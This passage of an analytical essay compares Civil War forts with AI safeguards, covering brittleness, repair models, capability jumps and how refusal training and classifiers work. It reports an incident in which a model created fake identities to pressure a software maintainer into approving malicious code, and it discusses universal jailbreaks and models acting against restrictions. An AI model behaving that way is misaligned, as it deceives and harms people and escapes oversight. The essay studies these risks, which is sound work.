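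Gillmore began his main bombardment of Sumter on 17 August, while Wagner was still holding out. His guns fired over Wagner from about 3,400 to 4,300 yards away from Sumter, at least twice as far as the breaching guns had been from Pulaski. In seven days they fired 5,009 projectiles, weighing 552,683 pounds in total, and about half hit the fort. In a report of 24 August, printed in *Series I Volume XXVIII*, Gillmore called Sumter "a shapeless and harmless mass of ruins". The fort had one working gun, which pointed at Charleston.

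Wagner was an excellent earthwork and it held, but it stood too close to Sumter to protect it. The Confederates had placed it to keep an enemy out of breaching range of the larger fort, and sixteen months after Pulaski they had again underestimated that range. Gillmore, who was able to wreck Sumter as a result, thought Wagner should have stood two miles further south.

The Confederates then replaced Sumter's artillerymen with 320 fresh troops and held the ruin. On the night of 8 September, 400 Union sailors and marines set out in small boats to capture it, expecting to find almost nobody there. The garrison drove them off in twenty minutes with muskets, grenades and lumps of masonry, killing, wounding or capturing 124. From late October Gillmore bombarded the fort for another 41 days, now from less than a mile away, and levelled much of the wall facing the sea. But the fallen brick piled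 up against what was still standing, and the garrison packed it with sand. In November the Confederate engineer at the fort predicted that once the guns had worn the fort down to the lower casemates, the debris would be too thick to batter any further. The Union admiral, John Dahlgren, thought one side of this "heap of rubbish" looked "invincible".

A third major bombardment in the summer of 1864 put another 14,666 rounds into the fort and killed sixteen of the garrison. Men carried in thousands of sandbags from the city by night and filled each casemate when it was breached. By February 1865 the fort had been hit by about 3,500 tons of metal, but the garrison left only on 17 February, because Sherman's army had marched through the interior of South Carolina and got behind Charleston.

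Barnes considers Sumter "stronger than ever militarily" by the end, which is true of its ability to keep infantry out, but as a fort for fighting ships it had failed within a week. Its builders had planned for 135 guns. For some time after August 1863 it had none that could fight ships, then it had three, and later six.

It is less clear how much that loss mattered, since the Union fleet never entered the harbour. Dahlgren feared that riflemen in the ruins would shoot at the crews clearing obstructions from the channel. Gillmore thought this a poor excuse and believed the fleet's best chance came in the ten or fifteen days after 23 August, when Sumter was helpless and the inner defences were still weak. Within weeks the Confederates had dug out the dismounted guns and set up several elsewhere in the harbour.

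### How the sand forts fell

Sand protected people sheltering under it, but not the gunners, who worked on top of it in open batteries. At Port Royal in South Carolina, in November 1861, the Confederates had crowded their artillery into two small earthworks with no bombproof shelters. A Union fleet steamed round the harbour firing into them and drove the crews out before it had seriously damaged either fort. Gillmore's remedy was to spread the guns along the shore in ones and twos. Wagner had a bombproof, but its guns often stopped firing because their crews were exposed while working them.

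Infantry could exploit this. Gillmore believed that nobody could have captured Wagner except by digging trenches up to its ditch and then assaulting it or threatening to. The campaign for Morris Island took 58 days, and Hippensteel puts the losses at almost 2,500 Union soldiers and 640 Confederates. Dahlgren wrote that the delay had given the Confederates time to turn Fort Johnson, on the inner harbour, "from a forlorn old fort into a powerful earthwork". Gillmore denied that Wagner had ever been in the fleet's way, and each man had an interest in blaming the other for the failure to reach Charleston.

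Fort McAllister, which ironclads had bombarded for hours at a time without success, fell much faster to a land attack. In December 1864 Sherman arrived outside Savannah after his march from Atlanta, and needed the Ogeechee River to bring up supplies. The fort had 230 defenders, and he sent between 3,500 and 4,000 men against it. Union marksmen kept the garrison away from its guns for much of the afternoon of 13 December, killing or wounding six of the eight men in one gun crew. At about five o'clock the infantry charged. The first men inside got round the end of a line of stakes that should have extended into the river. They took the fort in about twenty minutes. The Union lost 24 dead and 110 wounded, most of them to land mines.

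Fort Fisher, which kept the port of Wilmington, North Carolina, open until nearly the end of the war, was about ten times the size of Wagner. According to Eldridge, it too withstood smoothbores and rifled guns. It fell only when troops stormed it from the land in a bloody assault in January 1865.

Earthworks could therefore fail suddenly too. Once enough infantry reached the parapet, a sand fort could fall in less time than Gillmore's guns had needed to visibly damage Pulaski. Better artillery had little to do with this, since Sherman's men could have stormed McAllister in much the same way with the weapons of 1816, if they had been as numerous and the garrison as small.

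### Cheap and quick

Eldridge argues that the Confederates built in sand mostly out of necessity, rather than because they had learned from Pulaski that it resisted rifled guns. Every fort they began before April 1862 was already an earthwork. With an enemy on their coast, they lacked the time, money and materials for brick, but they had soil, timber and enslaved labourers.

His argument holds for McAllister but less well for Charleston, where Wagner was at least partly a response to rifled guns. When General P. G. T. Beauregard, the commander there, heard what these guns had done to Pulaski, he began to strengthen the city's defences with sand. His men built new sand forts on Morris Island and banked sand against the brick of Fort Moultrie.

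Earth was already outlasting exposed masonry under heavy fire from land in the 1850s, before rifled siege guns were common. Rifling increased the distance at which the difference mattered. At Sevastopol in the Crimean War, Russian earthworks withstood a British and French siege for eleven months in 1854 and 1855, when nearly all the heavy guns were smoothbores. The stone tower on the Malakoff hill lost its guns on the first day of the bombardment, while the earthworks around it stayed in action until French infantry stormed them.

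The US government was slow to act on this. In 1870 Sherman, by then the Army's commanding general, recommended scattered earthen batteries, but Congress kept the masonry forts in the hope that they could be armoured. A new programme of dispersed, single-tier batteries, built of reinforced concrete padded with earth, began only after the Endicott report of 1886.

By then artillery was changing again. In *Modern Fortresses and Their Defence*, an 1895 lecture in Berlin, the German engineer captain Schroeter described the arrival of longer shells, high explosives and smokeless powder. Gunners could now hit a fort accurately from far away while staying almost invisible. Schroeter judged the forts of the time "totally insufficient", given their materials and how engineers had used them. He was speaking of forts in general and described no trial of the new shells against a plain sand bank, so it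 is hard to tell how much worse Wagner would have fared. He also thought engineers had already solved the problem with masonry, iron and sand, for any government willing to pay.

Hippensteel says that no raised parapet of the Civil War type, whatever its mixture of sand, silt and clay, could have survived the artillery of the First World War. Soldiers in that war still relied on earth for protection, but they dug into it instead of piling it up where gunners could see it.

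## What makes a defence brittle

Fort McAllister withstood ironclads but fell quickly to infantry, and Fort Pulaski deterred ships but fell quickly to guns on land. The speed of a collapse is therefore a poor guide to whether a defence was brittle, unless we also know what attacked it.

### Brittleness, strength and margin

A defence is brittle against a given kind of stress if it gives little protection once that stress exceeds its design limit. A defence degrades gracefully if its protection falls in proportion to the stress, which leaves people time to notice and respond. A defence's margin is the difference between the stress it faces now and the stress at which it fails.

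These definitions are close to what engineers mean by "brittle", though the word has no settled meaning outside the study of materials. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses it to mean "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past its boundaries. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), which covers power grids, transport and other infrastructure, adopts that definition but found hardly anyone else in the field using the term. Its search found 64 articles on resilience that mentioned "brittle", and all but three were about materials, construction mechanics or ecology.

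Graceful degradation is a more familiar idea, especially in computing. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes it as a controlled reduction in what a system does as more of its machines fail, with the most critical services running longest. It usually takes deliberate design. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does it for its search engine, Bing. As traffic rises, the whole product moves through up to six preset states, which engineers have tested in advance. Bing saves computing power in these states by examining fewer documents or skipping a computationally demanding model. With traffic at more than twice its normal peak, the relevance of the results drops by less than half a point on Microsoft's scale.

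A structure can be strong and still brittle, as two concrete beams show. Each is a metre long and 10 centimetres deep, with steel bars along the bottom. In Think Up's teaching video *Bending Failure of an Over-Reinforced Concrete beam*, a beam with too much steel carries almost 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes, before the concrete at the top crushes and the beam suddenly loses its strength. The beam in Think Up's *Bending Failure of an Under-Reinforced Concrete Beam* has less steel and carries only 9 kilonewtons, but its steel starts to yield first, and cracks open in the concrete well before the beam gives way. Both beams bend by about the same amount, 7.3 and 7.5 millimetres at most. Engineers prefer the weaker beam because people can see that it is failing while it still holds its load.

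In *Robust Design in Systems Physics* (2018), Klishin, Kirkley and colleagues apply the same distinction to arranging equipment inside a ship. A strong arrangement withstands a lot of pressure from the rest of the design before it stops being workable, while a ductile, or non-brittle, one can shift a long way before it does. They treat the two properties as independent. They also found that an arrangement could change from brittle to ductile when the designers' tolerance for cost changed, which is another reason to specify what a design is brittle against.

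In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999) proposed measuring brittleness as performance within the design limits divided by performance beyond them. In an invented example, a defence that stops 90 attacks in 100 within its limits and 10 in 100 beyond them scores 9, while one that stops 70 and 50 scores 1.4. Oddly, improving a defence within its limits makes it count as more brittle, even if it gets no worse beyond them. The ratio is best read as a measure of how far protection drops, and it gives little indication of how much protection there is.

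A brittle defence can still be the better choice. Bush and colleagues weight performance on each side of the limit by how often conditions fall there. If a share *p* of attacks exceeds the limit, the brittle defence in the example stops 90 − 80*p* attacks in 100 and the other stops 70 − 20*p*, so the brittle one does better as long as *p* is under a third. This weighting may be good enough for weather. But an attacker who learns where the limit is can exceed it every time, and the brittle defence then stops 10 attacks in 100 while the other stops 50.

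Brittleness is also different from a thin margin, because a brittle defence may be safe if its margin is wide, while one that degrades gracefully may already be failing. Pulaski's walls were always brittle against siege guns, but this hardly mattered while the nearest firm ground was well outside breaching range. Brittleness becomes dangerous when a defence's owners overestimate its margin. *Big is Fragile* (2016) contrasts this hidden fragility with that of an egg, which everyone handles with care, or an electric fuse, which engineers intend to break. It predicts that hidden fragility will be normal in systems designed by experts. The prediction rests on psychological theory, and although Pulaski fits it well, one fort is weak evidence.

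### Single points of failure

A defence can be brittle even if it doesn't depend on a single part. Removing single points of failure does help, and NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency, recommends duplicating parts to do so. But it warns that one event can make identical copies all fail in the same way, which engineers call common mode failure. Five walls like Pulaski's, one behind the other, would have had no single point of failure and would have taken longer to breach, but the same rifled guns could have knocked down each in turn. The guide therefore recommends diversity, meaning protections that don't share a weakness.

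A defence that depends on one part can still fail gradually. Battery Wagner's garrison relied on a single bombproof, but its sand cover wore down slowly enough for the men to foresee the loss and leave.

### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers call a sudden failure of this kind a cliff edge effect. The *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as severely abnormal conditions that follow an abrupt change in a facility's state after "a small deviation in a parameter". *«Cliff Edge Effects» in Safety Justification and Operation of NPP Units* (2022) gives water boiling on a fuel rod as one example. The bubbles carry heat away well until slightly more heat makes them merge into a film of steam. The film insulates the rod, and the rod's temperature jumps.

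Britain's nuclear regulator applies the idea to the consequences of failure. In a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, it asks operators to show that a small change in an assumption would not cause a disproportionate rise in radiological harm. A cliff edge can therefore be a sharp rise in either the chance of failure or the harm that failure does, two of the three meanings of sudden failure set out earlier.

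The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi drew more attention to the subject. The IAEA afterwards revised its requirements so that designs need adequate margins against events worse than those the engineers planned for, and against cliff edges in particular. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations against External Hazards* (IAEA, 2024) explains how to look for them. Cliff edges are easy to identify for floods, because a plant's condition deteriorates quickly once the water rises beyond a narrow band of levels.

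With earthquakes, the chance of failure usually rises more gradually as they get stronger, because both the shaking and the strength of the equipment vary across a plant. But an earthquake can also liquefy the soil under the whole site or break a dam upstream, making many safety systems fail together. In such cases, the chance of failure rises sharply over a narrow range of earthquake strengths.

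The report also describes a "non-classic" cliff edge, which needs no single triggering event. Suppose a plant has 50 components, each of which can fail independently, and the failure of any one is enough to disable it. The chance that the plant fails is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^50,

where *q* is the chance that a given component fails. If *q* is 0.1 per cent, the plant has about a 5 per cent chance of failing. At 1 per cent this rises to about 40 per cent, and at 5 per cent to 92 per cent. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the IAEA.) Every component still has a 95 per cent chance of surviving at that point, but the plant almost certainly fails. A defence with many possible openings can therefore be brittle as a whole even when each part weakens slowly.

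The nuclear experience also counts against inferring, in the argument about AI, that a defence will fail just beyond the threat it was designed for. The IAEA report calls this assumption about earthquakes "an old, very conservative concept" that engineers abandoned decades ago. Modern standards for nuclear structures aim for less than a 1 per cent chance of unacceptable performance in the design earthquake and about a 10 per cent chance in a much stronger one. Plants that have been through strong earthquakes have often done better than their designs required, partly because engineers' cautious assumptions at several stages added up.

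Designers had not necessarily measured that extra strength, though, because traditional design checked each part against the limits in a code and any margin was a by-product. Many countries now assess new plants against earthquakes 1.5 to 1.67 times as strong as the design earthquake, but the IAEA notes that these factors came from purely qualitative arguments and that "adequate margin" is hard to define in numbers. One reasonable approach is to ensure that only very rare events are large enough to reach a cliff edge. This works for earthquakes, since strong ones are rarer than weak ones, but it works less well when an opponent is trying to reach the edge.

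### A model of damage and repair

Sand forts differed from brick ones in ease of repair as well as in margin and brittleness. McAllister's garrison could repair its sand fort overnight. A small model with invented numbers helps to illustrate why repair mattered, though nobody has fitted it to a siege or to an AI system.

Let damage arrive at a steady rate of *a* units a day, and let the defenders repair up to *r* units a day. (Here *a* is a rate of damage, not the attack success rate of the first section.) The defence fails when unrepaired damage reaches a total of *M*. If *a* exceeds *r*, damage builds up by *a* − *r* each day, so the defence lasts

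*M* ÷ (*a* − *r*) days.

Otherwise the defence holds indefinitely. Damage to a fort is broken brick or displaced sand, while damage to an AI safeguard might be the bypasses that attackers know and the developer has not yet patched.

The table compares a repairable defence with one that can take three times as much damage but cannot be repaired.

| Damage per day (*a*) | Repairable defence (*M* = 100, *r* = 10) | Unrepairable defence (*M* = 300, *r* = 0) |
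|---|---|---|
| 9 | Holds indefinitely | 33 days |
| 12 | 50 days | 25 days |
| 24 | 7 days | 12.5 days |

The repairable defence also has a sharp threshold, at 10 units a day. An attack of 9 units a day never succeeds, but one a third heavier, at 12, succeeds in 50 days. Doubling the attack from 12 to 24 cuts that time by a factor of seven, because the damage left after each day's repairs rises from 2 units to 14. The same doubling only halves the time the unrepairable defence lasts. Both defences last 20 days against an attack of 15 units a day, and the unrepairable one lasts longer against heavier attacks.

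An attack just above the repair rate, at 10.5 units a day, would take 200 days to destroy the repairable defence, and its owners could watch the damage accumulate and look for more labour. The defence collapses quickly only if the attack jumps well past the repair rate. Against an attack of 12 units a day, doubling the bulk *M* to 200 postpones failure from 50 days to 100, while raising the repair rate *r* from 10 to 12 prevents it.

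Attackers can also lower the repair rate. If they stop all repairs, the attack of 9, which would otherwise never succeed, succeeds in 11 days. Gillmore used mortars and lights to largely stop Wagner's garrison from making repairs.

Without repair, any attack that does lasting damage eventually succeeds, however large *M* is. Such a defence is safe only while attacks do no lasting damage, or so little that no attacker would wait for it to add up. At 0.3 units a day, the unrepairable defence in the table would last nearly three years. Brick walls had this kind of safety while guns did little lasting damage from a distance. Rifled guns raised the damage rate, and where the garrison could not rebuild a wall under fire, only its thickness delayed a breach.

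The two kinds of defence also differ in how much warning they give. A garrison that repairs 9 units a day and can manage 10 knows how close it is to its limit. Woods uses "saturation" for how much of a system's capacity to respond current demands have already used up, and argues that organisations should monitor it. Decompensation is Woods's term for responses becoming too slow to keep up with events, which happens in the model when *a* is greater than *r*. But a wall that guns can't reach looks the same whether they fall short by a mile or by a few yards, so a long record of no damage is very weak evidence about its margin.

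### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a defence is brittle at the end, by treating it as fully protective until damage reaches *M* and useless afterwards. If a defence instead lost some protection with each unit of damage, its owners might abandon or reinforce it long before *M*. The model also ignores where damage falls. The brick lost at Pulaski mattered so much because it all came from one corner.

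It leaves out chance as well. Suppose damage arrives one unit at a time at random moments, and the defenders take a random time over each repair, with the same average rates as before. Bush and colleagues use this kind of queue to describe a network router that drops data when messages arrive faster than it can forward them. If *a* is less than *r*, the average time before an undamaged defence first fails is

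*r* × [(*r*/*a*)^*M* − 1] ÷ (*r* − *a*)² − *M* ÷ (*r* − *a*).

With *M* = 100 and *r* = 10, an attack of 9 takes about a thousand years on average to succeed, while an attack of 9.9 takes about two. In the simple model neither would ever succeed, so "holds indefinitely" is a fair description only well below the threshold.

The rates would rarely stay constant. Attackers improve with practice, defenders tire, and damage can slow repair or cause further damage. Risvik and colleagues report a case of damage spreading at Bing, from before Microsoft had a way to degrade the whole product together. A new feature had increased demand on a shared AI service, and one data centre was already near capacity when a traffic spike lasting less than ten minutes pushed it over. The service stayed up by cutting back, but other services kept calling it, and delays and errors spread through them. The share of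 repeated searches that got identical answers fell from its normal level of about 90 per cent to about 63 per cent and took more than four hours to recover. The relevance of the results fluctuated for another two days, until engineers reduced the extra calls. The model could produce a slow recovery if there was almost no spare capacity, which may be part of the explanation, but it has no term for failures that cause more failures.

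## What counts as a capability jump

The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that capabilities will rise in jumps. But a rise can matter to a safeguard even if it doesn't appear as a jump on a graph of AI progress.

### A jump relative to a defence

A capability jump is an increase in ability that is large and fast enough to break an assumption behind a defence before anyone revises the defence. A new model may therefore count as a jump for one safeguard but not another.

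Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability rises by one point a month, an assumption fails six points above today's level, and revising the defence takes four months. If the owners start now, they finish two months early. If the pace doubles, the assumption fails in three months and they finish a month late, even though ability still rises at a constant rate. By contrast, a sudden gain of five points would do little harm to a defence with a margin of 20. Owners who start revising only after the assumption has failed will be too late at any pace.

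In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar idea, the "capability-control gap", which is what AI systems can do minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap does not by itself mean failure, since existing safeguards may still have an adequate margin, and that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The "points" above also lack an agreed scale. Nobody can determine a safeguard's margin from a general chart of AI progress without knowing which assumption the safeguard depends on.

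### Ability, scores and knowledge

People use "jump" for a change in what a model can do, how it scores on a test, or what anyone knows about it. One of these can change without the others. A score may jump after a small gain in ability if the test gives no credit for near misses, or barely move after a large gain if the model was already close to full marks. People may also learn a lot at once when somebody finally runs a good test, as they did about rifled guns from the gunnery trials of 1860.

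Researchers argued for years about whether language models' abilities appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that was right, the next increase in size might produce a dangerous ability without warning.

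Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit instead, the improvement became smooth.

Their point follows from arithmetic. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent.

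The choice of metric explains much of the suddenness but probably not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then rose, even under smooth metrics. Some of the remaining jumps can be predicted with effort. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gave weaker models extra training on a task and, in some cases, used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power could do the task.

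For defenders, the all-or-nothing score is more than an artefact, because the harm depends on whether the whole attack works. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attack also works with probability *p*^10. Smooth gains in reliability can therefore turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does. Partial credit is better for forecasting that change.

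### Whose ability rises

The story of the forts also runs together three developments that are separate in AI.

Attackers may gain better tools, including other AI models, which raises the attack success rate *a*. The guarded model may become more dangerous if misused, which raises the harm per success, *h*. Or the guarded model may itself act against its restrictions, in which case harm does not require an outside attacker.

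The rifled gun matches only the improvement in attackers' tools, because it was outside the wall, in enemy hands, and nothing inside Fort Pulaski had changed. A model becoming more dangerous would be like a magazine whose powder grew more explosive every year. A model acting against its restrictions would be more like a garrison turning its guns on the city it was supposed to protect, a danger that engineers' tables of wall thicknesses didn't address.

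One release can bring all three, because the same model can help people attack other companies' safeguards, do more damage if somebody gets past its own, and cause trouble without being asked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident shows that a model can behave this way, but neither it nor a chart of hacking ability can show whether the tendency rose suddenly.

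### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and limited it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a notable jump two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the new model "a step up" when performance was already improving rapidly.

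The most careful estimate of that step is in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review separates finding flaws in software from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

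On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. We would expect this kind of result from the arithmetic of multi-step attacks, though a large gain in underlying ability could also produce it.

Many people had nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons. Some published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored about as high as anyone could, so some scores hardly rose even though the model's ability had jumped. The difference became clear only on newer and harder tests.

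The number of software flaws found may have risen more than AI models' ability to find them. Across 21 organisations, the count of serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. A startup claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The review concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

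Whether this was a break in the trend depends on which factors are held constant. Mowshowitz concludes in *Claude Mythos #3* that it was not, given the model's larger size and the time since the last one, but that it still crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary". Both can be true because software owners rely on having some time to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and Epoch AI expected that wide access to such models would force them to patch much faster. By holding the model back, Anthropic gave some of them a head start. The rise in ability was the same either way, but the jump was smaller for owners who had time to prepare.

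### METR's estimate of the pace

The best evidence on whether progress as a whole has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

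Bot Mutiny reports that growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's internal index of ability was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the finding as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

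METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

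Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore relies on METR's judgement, especially for the 80 per cent figure, and the published index is only part of the case.

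The index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends on the statistical model behind the scale. It also covers tasks with clear right answers, which are the easiest to train on. Epoch AI gives the same warning about an earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). It found that the best score on its own general index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

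*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, raises a good objection based on that earlier break. It notes that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, so the leading edge of the industry has not doubled its pace twice, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. METR's concession about late 2025 is consistent with this explanation. Its answer for the months since then rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

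Others think the graph shows a step as well as a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step with no acceleration, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

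The disagreement matters more for next year than for this one. If Anthropic had a single delayed speed-up, its pace should stay at the new level. If AI is accelerating the work, each better model may speed up development of the next.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what the second possibility would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. For example, if each had supplied half of the earlier progress, methods would now have to supply three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count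 equally, the increase in labour productivity must be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.

Good ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The match is suggestive, but it depends on a very simple model and on people's impressions of their own productivity. Cotra naively extrapolates that, if the effect compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

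### How much warning each view implies

Suppose a safeguard has a margin worth twelve months of progress at the old pace. The table shows how long that margin would last at some of the rates above, and after a single step like the one Epoch AI measured.

| What happens | Months until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 12 |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 8.6 |
| 1.9 times | 6.3 |
| 2.8 times | 4.3 |
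| A step worth 3 months, then the old pace | 9 |
| A step worth 7 months, then the old pace | 5 |
| A step worth 13 months | 0 |

These figures treat very different abilities as interchangeable, so they are only a rough guide. A doubled pace and a seven-month step take away about the same amount of time. But owners who measure regularly can watch the margin shrink at the doubled pace, whereas a step removes seven months before they have seen any change. A step at the top of Epoch AI's interval would remove the whole margin.

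Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) predicts continuous improvement along a "jagged frontier", with models much better at some things than others. It also predicts that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so developers can test safety techniques on today's models and apply the lessons to later ones. Some researchers dispute this for alignment, which they expect to fail at a threshold. But the essay warns that even continuous progress will leave no "buffer" between the arrival of AIs capable of expert research and the wide use of powerful agents. People may recognise the transition only afterwards, as they do with recessions.

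Continuous progress is also hard to track once models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The test was nearly saturated by then, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A safeguard adequate only for models that scored below 20 hours might have had plenty of margin or none.

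A company can also be late to acknowledge that a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has another threshold, which it meets when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In early November it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

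Some forecasts leave very little time to revise anything. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He advises against plans that need more time than that would allow, and against plans that fail if progress is slower.

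## What AI safeguards assume about the model

A rise in ability breaks a safeguard only if the safeguard depended on the model or the attacker being less able. Developers rely on five main safeguards. Pre-release testing counts as two of them because it depends on both a closed test environment and what a failed test proves.

| Safeguard | What developers assume | What happens if they are wrong |
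|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | New requests resemble the training examples | Protection usually weakens request by request |
| Classifiers | Harmful exchanges look different from harmless ones | Protection weakens gradually, unless one attack works on a whole class of requests |
| Access limits | Outsiders cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere | Protection ends when such a model appears |
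| Closed test environments | The model cannot reach real systems | Protection ends at once |
| Inability argument | The model lacks a skill that the harm requires | The argument lapses once tests can no longer show this |

### Refusal training

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it to refuse harmful requests. They train it on examples of such requests with suitable replies, or on people's ratings of its answers. They also invent attacks and train the model to resist them.

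These safeguards assume that the requests a model receives in use will resemble those it was trained on. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety fine-tuning to adding security to a computer system after building it. A model can act on far more inputs than a late round of training can cover, so developers patch each attack as it appears while similar ones remain. Attacking also takes less work than defending, because a new attack may be just a new piece of text.

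People use more capable models for more things, which makes the assumption harder to rely on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards developed in training may not carry over to the varied settings in which autonomous models work. But a better model might recognise disguised requests more reliably, so it isn't obvious whether greater ability weakens or strengthens safeguards overall.

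Refusal training tends to weaken gradually, as attackers find more requests that the training missed. The exception is a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of harmful requests. A model can lose most of its protection in that class as soon as somebody finds one, although the weakness already existed.

### Classifiers

Classifiers are separate from refusal training, so they can block an exchange that the model should have refused and didn't. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The first version of these classifiers screened requests and answers separately. This increased computing use by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

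An answer can look harmless when read without the request, so Anthropic built a classifier that examines both together. It was much harder to get past but increased computing use by 50 per cent. To reduce this, Anthropic put a screen that needs less computing in front of the classifier.

The first screen is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers a network produces as it reads and writes. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds little computation. It checks all traffic and lets most of it through. Anything suspicious goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with the larger classifier and makes the final decision. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads only to a closer look, which users rarely notice.

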